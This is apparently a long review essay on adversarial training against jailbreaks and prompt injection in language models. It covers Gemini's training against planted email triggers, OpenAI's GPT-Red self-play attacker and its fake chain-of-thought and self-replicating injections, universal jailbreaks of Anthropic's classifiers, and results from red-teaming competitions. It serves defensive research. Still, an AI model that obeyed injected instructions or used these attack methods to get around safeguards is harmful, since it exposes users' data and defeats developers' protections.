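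The exact figures deserve little confidence. Near the top of the MMLU-Pro scale, a difference of a few points changes the prediction a lot, and a person's exam score may be a poor measure of their skill at finding attacks. The formula also assumes that current methods stay representative, but people learn from each other's discoveries. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this came from the models' safety training, which in one case seems to have included adversarial training.

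If contributors to a long collection of human attacks succeed less and less often, the collected data may have made the model more robust, or, given the general trend, the model may simply have become more capable than the contributors. In the second case, they will stop finding failures even though a stronger attacker can still find many. The same research suggests letting the attackers improve along with the model, for instance by giving contributors a capable model to use. Outside attackers can also use capable models, so newly released open models may put older systems at risk.

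### Machine-made strings and human-written attacks

Howe and colleagues' results with GCG strings are limited evidence about human-written attacks, because the two kinds of attack differ. A typical GCG string consists of unrelated words and fragments, and adding it to an email does not change whether the email is spam, so the correct label is known in advance. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, had to discard about a third of their human-written examples, largely because the labels were disputed.

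The attacked examples also all have the same form. A thousand of them may be enough to teach a model about meaningless strings at the end of a text, but a thousand human attacks could involve date arithmetic, unusual word meanings, sarcasm and many other difficulties. The fall from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds is therefore good evidence about repairing one attack family but weak evidence about how quickly a model could learn from people. The slope *s* also has no direct human counterpart, because a person's effort is measured in time and ingenuity rather than compute. Zaremba and colleagues' count of attempts is the closest substitute, but it covers only one model, which had no adversarial training for the purpose.

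GCG is the harder test in one respect, because it uses the model's internal gradients, which people attacking a chatbot through its ordinary interface can't see. Panfilov and colleagues note that human red-teamers often miss the unnatural inputs that such algorithms find. Automated methods missed some effective attacks that people devised, such as asking about a harmful act in the past tense or spreading a request over several messages. Data from either source can therefore miss failures that the other would reveal.

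Training on natural-language attacks does not necessarily protect against algorithmic ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version given further safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. With ten steps per request, the success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt fell from 98% to 75%. For the templates it fell only from 86% to 83%, and for GCG it rose from 36% to 67%. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the researchers did not test whether adding GCG attacks to the training data would have prevented the increase.

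## Production models retrained against successive attackers

The scaling experiments used only research models. A company whose chatbot reads its customers' email has to keep fixing the model as new attacks appear. Google and OpenAI have both described attacking their own models and training on the results. Most of this work concerns prompt injection through text that attackers plant in material the model reads.

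### Google's training of Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who wants private information. Suppose a user asks Gemini, Google's language model, to summarise her unread email, and one message contains planted instructions to send her passport number to a stranger. The paper calls these instructions a trigger. The attacker doesn't know the number or exactly what she will ask, so a good trigger has to work in many conversations.

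The team used three main automated attacks to find such triggers. In TAP, a language model writes many versions of a trigger, keeps the promising ones and revises them. Actor-Critic also produces ordinary language and revises it according to a score. Beam Search builds strings of largely random tokens. Finding a highly successful trigger against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

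Google then built training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. The team generated a wide range of conversations with different tools, such as email and document search, and different kinds of private information.
2. It used the automated attacks to produce many thousands of successful triggers and inserted them into the conversations.
3. For each successful attack, it generated a correct answer by adding a warning to the prompt that told Gemini not to reveal private information. It kept only the answers that ignored the trigger and did what the user had asked.

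Gemini learned to imitate these answers. It also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying an answer to copy.

The team next ran the attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, so the triggers could adapt to the retrained model. The test conversations and private details were new. The email tool had appeared in the training data, but the calendar tool had not. The table shows how often each attack obtained a passport number.

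| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points, but it varies widely between attacks. Beam Search almost stopped working, much as Howe and colleagues' models quickly learned to ignore meaningless strings at the end of a text. TAP still succeeded in about half the email conversations and nearly all the calendar ones. Finding its best calendar trigger took 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0, so the training had not made the search longer. Actor-Critic's success rate fell more on the unfamiliar tool than on email, so the improvement was not limited to email.

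Gemini 2.5 looked far more robust against old triggers than in the adaptive tests. Shi and colleagues used 1,799 prompts with triggers optimised against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The team says it would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

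Even the adaptive tests used the same attack algorithms as the training. Shi and colleagues accept that the training may protect against unknown attacks, but that this protection can't be quantified. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from the other differences between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. They suspect that the newer model's greater capability made it easier to attack in ordinary language. If so, the training had a larger effect than the table shows.

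The plain warning from the third step worked much better against TAP than training did. When the team added the warning to Gemini 2.0's prompt, TAP succeeded in only 10.8% of calendar conversations. Training was in effect an attempt to get the same caution without the warning, and with training alone TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time. With both, it succeeded 6.2% of the time. The warning may be suited mainly to this simple test, though, and it would get in the way of a user who really did want to send someone her passport number.

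### The Atlas browser agent

Google's account covers one cycle of attack and repair, while OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a cycle that the company meant to keep running. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user, so text planted on any page or in any email might redirect the agent.

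OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. This model could test a draft attack in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hoped that access to it would help it find attacks before they did.

In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

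After the automated attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent against it, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the new version to all Atlas users. The company also planned to copy techniques it saw real attackers using and put them through the same cycle. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so the episode shows that the cycle can run on a live product but not how much protection it gave.

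OpenAI didn't expect the cycle to end, writing that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim was to keep making attacks more difficult and costly, a much weaker goal than the broad robustness in the optimistic prediction.

### Training an attacker and its defenders together

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much larger version of the automated attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *GPT-Red*. (Eric Wallace, the first author, had also led the twenty-round experiment with human writers.) Wallace and colleagues argue that existing collections of attacks, whether from people, other models or real incidents, are so small that a model trained on them soon overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), adds that human exercises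 take a lot of time and can't produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, at that time OpenAI's best model. It then learned through self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time. Each iteration has six steps:

1. The system selects a defender and a task, such as searching the web or editing code. It also selects a place where an outsider could insert text, such as one web page or one email.
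2. GPT-Red receives a malicious goal, for instance to copy private data to an outside server.
3. It writes a draft, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the draft. Eventually it submits one attack.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider could not control. A rejected attack earns no reward.
5. The defender encounters the submitted attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
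6. Both models train on the outcome.

The defender has to finish its task, so it can't win by refusing everything, which would have counted as safe in Liu and colleagues' version of self-play.

The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

Another, smaller experiment tested whether the attacker needed to keep learning. It compared defenders trained against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The third attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests. This comparison is similar to the one between static and dynamic data in the twenty-round experiment, except that the attacker here is a machine and, in the third case, changes too.

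The attacker's success rate rose and fell during self-play, dropping when the defender learned to resist one approach and recovering when the attacker found another. The attacker started with crude commands to disregard earlier instructions and later developed more elaborate deceptions. Later versions of the attacker also outperformed earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones. These results support the optimist's premise that attackers switch to new attacks when their old ones stop working.

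In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Tava's attackers did even when their defender kept training. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that one approach was unlikely to beat them all. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one defender did not always beat the others. This is fairly direct evidence of different weaknesses, like the blocking patterns in the Gandalf game. For the finished GPT-Red, however, the team judged the variety of attacks by reading them.

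### GPT-Red compared with people

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents through planted text. The security company Gray Swan AI led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. OpenAI made its own copy of the competition's scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and had GPT-Red write new attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

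Some of this gap comes from being able to test and revise attacks. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target. It did much better when it could try out drafts, and GPT-Red did better still.

Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. This comparison did not measure that ability, because the scenarios and goals were already fixed. It also supports only part of OpenAI's case against human data, because it shows that GPT-Red succeeds more often but does not show that its attacks are better training material. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, the attacks that fooled a model most often were not the ones that helped most in training.

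GPT-Red can also beat a system whose design it doesn't fully know. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices over a chat service. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents. It also achieved its other two goals, getting a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

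### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning for the GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override rules set by OpenAI or an app's developer, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. The benchmark doesn't cover indirect injections, which use planted text. The ratio also doesn't show how often Sol still fails, since the failure rate could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

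The clearest improvement was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks. A reasoning model works through a problem in a private chain of thought before it answers. An early version of GPT-Red learned to write text resembling this reasoning, so that the defending model treated the attacker's plan as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the paper, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of them, so about 4% succeeded.

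This looks like a broader repair than KataGo achieved for its rings, because GPT-5.6 resisted new attacks of this family as well as the ones it had trained on. But GPT-Red wrote those new attacks too, and people or other programs might write the same kind of attack differently.

The models also differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, reports results on a fixed set of attacks planted in connected services such as email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them, GPT-5.2 97.1% and GPT-5.5 all of them. According to the paper, OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors in training since GPT-5.2, but the announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the starting point. If the announcement is right, most of the gain on this benchmark had another cause, because it came with GPT-5.2. Comparing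 GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks would have separated the causes, but the paper doesn't do this.

The improvement apparently didn't come from the model refusing more requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected and that tests for needless refusals showed no problem.

### Attempts and scenarios

GPT-5.6's failure rate depends heavily on where the attacks come from and how failures are counted. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the next flagship model and includes a test Gray Swan ran with attacks from its 2026 competitions.

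| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, revising its drafts | 0.05% of attempts |
| Indirect injections in the 2025 competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, revising its drafts | 3.77% of attempts |
| Attacks and tasks held out of training | GPT-Red | 11% to just under 50% of attacks, depending on the test |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None |
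| 1,810 selected attacks from the 2026 competitions | Competition entrants | 27.0% of scenarios within 15 attempts |

The first, second and last rows are for Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports corresponding indirect rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheaper models. Sol, the most capable of the three, was therefore slightly the easiest to attack, which fits Shi and colleagues' observation that Gemini did not become more robust just by becoming more capable.

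The third row is much worse than the first two because OpenAI deliberately made that test difficult. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some tasks from training, including all agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. Resisting more than half of such attacks is real generalisation to unfamiliar tasks, but it is far below 99.95%.

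The per-attempt success rates count every query that GPT-Red made to the defender, including its early drafts. If GPT-Red broke every scenario after 26 failed attempts, its per-attempt success rate would be only 3.7%. So the 3.77% can't be compared with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios it broke.

According to SuperAlign, which reproduces figures from Anthropic's own tests, attacks on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so some cases must be much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding setting, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts.

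### A different attacker

The rates for GPT-Red have a more basic weakness as evidence of broad robustness, because GPT-Red also supplied the training data. New scenarios can show whether GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings, but not whether it resists an attacker that uses different methods.

GPT-Red was a more demanding opponent than a list of old attacks because it could revise its drafts in response to GPT-5.6's outputs. But it had completed its own training against models no newer than GPT-5.5. In the Go experiments, the final defender reliably beat the attackers it had trained against but often lost to newly trained ones. The 0.05% for GPT-5.6 measures only its resistance to the attacker it trained against. OpenAI could test it against a new one by training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and then counting GPT-Red's successes. OpenAI does say that as it continued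 to scale up self-play, it found new threats that could break existing models.

GPT-5.6's jailbreak results suggest that its protection was fairly specific. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, multi-message attacks and attacks involving images. In OpenAI's test of multi-message jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors, despite its large gains against prompt injection. OpenAI treats these results as only a rough guide because it was still changing the test. Even so, they fit the sceptic's prediction that improvement would be concentrated on the kinds of attack used in training.

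GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition; the one apparent success was a grading error. Competition attacks from early 2026 succeeded in more than a quarter of scenarios, even though entrants wrote them before GPT-5.6 came out and so could not have adapted them to it. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan selected the newer attacks, allowed 15 attempts and included coding and computer use. But OpenAI's perfect score on the older set was a poor guide to how the model would handle newer attacks from the same kind of competition.

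GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after more GPT-Red-style training, allows a comparison of progress on the two kinds of test. GPT-Red's success rate with indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21% of attempts, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, those rates would equal about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a three- to fourfold improvement. That assumption is crude, as the Claude figures show, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with some safeguards switched on. Still, it seems that a worthwhile part of the gain measured with GPT-Red carried over to attacks from other sources, but much of it did not.

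OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from attackers that had supplied none of its training data. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from such an attacker. Other held-out attackers could adapt over several messages, and OpenAI describes them as "quite different" from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these too. This is the best evidence in the developers' own records that adversarial training can yield broad robustness, because the tests changed the attacker as well as the scenario. However, OpenAI's own red-teaming produced these attackers, and Astra differed from its predecessors in much more than its adversarial training.

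GPT-Red was still finding new kinds of failure after Astra's release. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that on September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed injections that spread like a computer worm. In simulations, agents that read one copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against self-replication. The disclosure came three weeks after GPT-Red's success rate on the standard test fell to 0.21%, so the low rate did not mean that GPT-Red had no new kinds of attack left to find.

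## Deployed safeguards tested by outside red-teamers

Outside red-teamers are a harder test for a chatbot than GPT-Red was for GPT-5.6, because their attacks need not resemble anything in the developer's training data. Government testers, bounty hunters and competition entrants have spent thousands of hours attacking deployed chatbots.

Outside red-teamers' results apply to the whole system a company deploys. Besides training the chatbot, a company may add separate classifiers that scan each conversation and block harmful content, so a good result may not come from adversarial training.

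### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, it got answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

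For each of two leading systems released six months apart, the institute also timed how long an expert took to find a single attack that got the system to comply with a high share of requests for help with biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first system and over seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a change "between model generations", but the institute refers only to two leading systems, which may have come from different companies.

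The two times measure rather different work, because the red-teamer broke the first system with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the second. If nobody had published the first attack, the ratio might have been much smaller. The test also measured only whether the system complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

Xander Davies, a member of the institute's red team, called expert time a "pretty rough metric" in a talk. Davies also explained in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress. If the team became more skilled during those six months, the fortyfold rise understates how much harder the second system was to break.

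The institute credits the improvement to extra safety training, models that monitor conversations in real time, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Only the last closely resembles adversarial data collection, and the timings can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

Protection also varied widely. Davies reported that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much each company had invested in building and testing defences, and to which products it gave its best defences. A classifier that detects dangerous biology, for example, won't stop a request for help with fraud.

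More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Models with downloadable weights were especially hard to protect, because anyone with a copy can easily remove its refusals and turn off any monitoring, and the company can't fix copies it doesn't control.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

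Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built one of the defences that the institute credits. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trained them without relying mainly on collected attacks:

1. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
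2. Claude used the rules to generate a large number of artificial prompts and answers in every category.
3. Anthropic varied these examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. It trained one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check Claude's answers. To limit needless refusals, it also trained them on harmless questions that a contractor had produced.

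The company then paid outsiders to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, despite a reward of up to $15,000. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

An updated, less strict version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying.

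In the first five days of Anthropic's challenge, no participant got the model to answer all eight questions. Four did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case of one. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. If it had ended the challenge after five days, it would have reported no successful attack.

The two results, no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours and one in 3,700 hours, differ less than they appear to. If people find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, there is a 44% chance that 3,000 hours will produce none. The public testers also had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have fixed a commercial product during the attack.

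### The 2026 version

Further testing revealed two classes of attack that succeeded because separate classifiers checked the prompt and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the two with an "exchange" classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic then reduced the compute required by having a lighter classifier screen every conversation and pass on only suspicious ones for further checking. In the final version, the first check is a probe of Claude's internal activity, which uses very little compute.

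Red-teamers attacked four designs. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight at that level of detail.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty participants |
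|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version, which largely solved the prototype's practical problems. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

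Whether the final version is more robust than the two-stage one is less certain. At the two-stage version's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would produce at most one high-risk vulnerability nearly half the time. There is better evidence that robustness improved with the change from separate classifiers to designs that read the whole exchange. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction only about one time in twenty. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the target questions, the bounty's terms and the Claude models behind the classifiers also changed between tests.

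### What the rules cover

Collected attacks include only what somebody thought to write, which is why most rare types of failure were still missing after 10,000 examples in the earlier coverage calculation. Written rules can fill some of those gaps in advance. With a rule that a quoted insult is still an insult, the chat company could have generated thousands of film quotations before any attacker tried one, although somebody would first have had to think of quotations.

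Anthropic's rules define forbidden subjects, which are easier to list than the countless ways of asking about them. However an attacker words a request, a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some recoverable form, so a classifier that recognises this information could stop many types of attack. Each repair would then be much broader than KataGo's repairs, which covered only particular shapes of ring.

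The record supports this only in part. The rules covered the subjects well, but Anthropic still relied on known jailbreaks for the style of some examples. It also relied on red-teamers to find two general weaknesses in its first design, which it fixed by changing what the classifier reads. Collected attacks may have entered the later training data too. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training, which implies that they had used other red-teamers' work. On those exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. That is a good result on attacks from new people, but nobody had adapted those attacks to the probe.

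Nobody appears to have compared these classifiers with otherwise identical ones trained on the same number of collected attacks. Rules may cover more than collected failures do, or Anthropic may have produced far more training data than any group of contributors could write.

The narrow subject probably accounts for much of the success. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with chemical weapons, so a classifier can be strict without annoying many users. AISI makes the same point about subjects with few harmless uses. Rules for requests about computer security would be much harder to write, because defenders and criminals often need the same information. Blocking a few subjects can protect against the worst misuse, but it doesn't make the chatbot robust in general.

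### What hours can and cannot establish

A long search without a successful attack does provide evidence about cost. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate per hour of effort. If none turns up in *T* hours, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about

$$\frac{3}{T}.$$

The upper limit for the final version, based on 1,736 hours of testing, is one universal jailbreak per 579 hours. If an hour of this work costs $50, finding one should cost at least $29,000 on average. This result is useful to a company whose likely attackers have less time and money than that.

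The estimate applies only to people who search with the same skill and tools as the participants. It also averages over everyone, while the most skilled may need far less time. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours, and the four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers took 27 hours each on average. A developer's total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it isn't directly comparable to the seven hours that one AISI expert needed.

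Red-teaming hours cover only the attacks that people tried, so an untried attack may still succeed. For example, bounty participants made 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that checks prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, and $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

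Those prices exclude most of the work of developing the attack, which took the institute months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute ran the attack on OpenAI's system from accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary user who triggered as many warnings would probably have lost access. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

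Still, a single figure can't describe how much effort the attack takes, because the first attacker has to discover the method, while anyone who obtains it afterward only has to run it. The first system in AISI's timing test took 10 minutes to break because someone else had already discovered the method.

Some testers now report the dollar cost of an attack instead of the hours it takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates the cost of reliably getting a model to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and an attack on the subject that Grok protected worst cost $24. The four models were available at the same time, so the more than hundredfold spread supports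 AISI's view that a company's investment matters a great deal. Like estimates in hours, the $14,000 figure is limited because it depends on which attacks FAR.AI ran.

A month earlier, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had reported a much quicker success. The two reports need not conflict, since getting one forbidden answer, or answers on a lightly protected subject, is easier than finding a universal jailbreak for the best-protected subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity rating to make such reports easier to compare. The rating would grade a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026).

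### Competitions on prompt injection

Rules about forbidden subjects do little to prevent prompt injection because the same action can be legitimate or malicious. An agent might mark an email as read because its user asked it to or because an attacker wants to hide an urgent contract deadline, so a defence has to work out who requested the action. Static tests can also be misleading. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could defeat many published defences with very low reported attack success rates.

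Public competitions let many people try their own attacks on several models. In one that Gray Swan ran with AISI in 2025, entrants got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour. Gray Swan reported success rates of 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that entrants caused 60,000 violations, about one in every 25 chats, and that 15 to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

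The later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested only attacks that used planted text. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

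Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, but people still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. OpenAI's GPT-Red later succeeded far more often than people did in a copy of these scenarios, so the human results don't measure what a stronger attacker could do.

Google had trained Gemini 2.5 against automated attacks of this general kind, yet outsiders broke the Pro model more often than any other in the competition. This doesn't show that the training failed, since nobody tested the same model without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also differed from most of the other models in using extended reasoning, which only three models did.

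For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The models stayed the same throughout, so entrants could keep exploiting a weakness they had found, and Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. The steady rise therefore shows that the models remained breakable under sustained attack, but it doesn't show that people kept finding new kinds of failure.

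A few attacks worked across a wide range of scenarios and models. One participant submitted 63 close variants of the same attack, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four other groups of attacks also worked widely with only small changes, and three of those groups each came entirely from one participant. A larger crowd may help mainly because it is more likely to include someone who finds such an attack.

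### Which attacks transfer

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the competition's models and two others. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of them and Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable, on 53%. Attacks that had beaten strong models transferred much better than those that had beaten weak ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

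Attacks on an easily fooled model may reveal little about the weaknesses of a strong one, so a developer collecting adversarial data should probably have people attack the strongest version of its model. Bartolo and colleagues found evidence against this in question answering, where RoBERTa learned nearly as much from questions that had fooled a much weaker model. But a model can learn something useful even from attacks that fail against it. Bartolo and colleagues measured what a model learned from training on the failures, while Dziemian and colleagues measured only whether an existing attack worked.

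The wide transfer also somewhat supports the optimist's premise that many failures share a manageable number of causes. If attacks on Opus 4.5 exploit a weakness common to most models, fixing it might stop a wide range of them. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness lies in how models learn to follow instructions. They doubt that training will be enough, and recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

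Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the same attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that gap exists because the set included attacks that had already succeeded against the older model. The organisers also gave each company the attacks on its own models. Old competition attacks are therefore a weaker test of later models, which may have been trained on them. Such training could help explain GPT-5.6's perfect score on the 2025 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

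Gray Swan also uses attacks from its competitions to test new models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, has a 5.7% chance of failing on a single attempt in the chemical test and 6.2% in the biological one. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance in the chemical test. If attempts were independent, a series of 50 would make Astra fail at least once about half the time.
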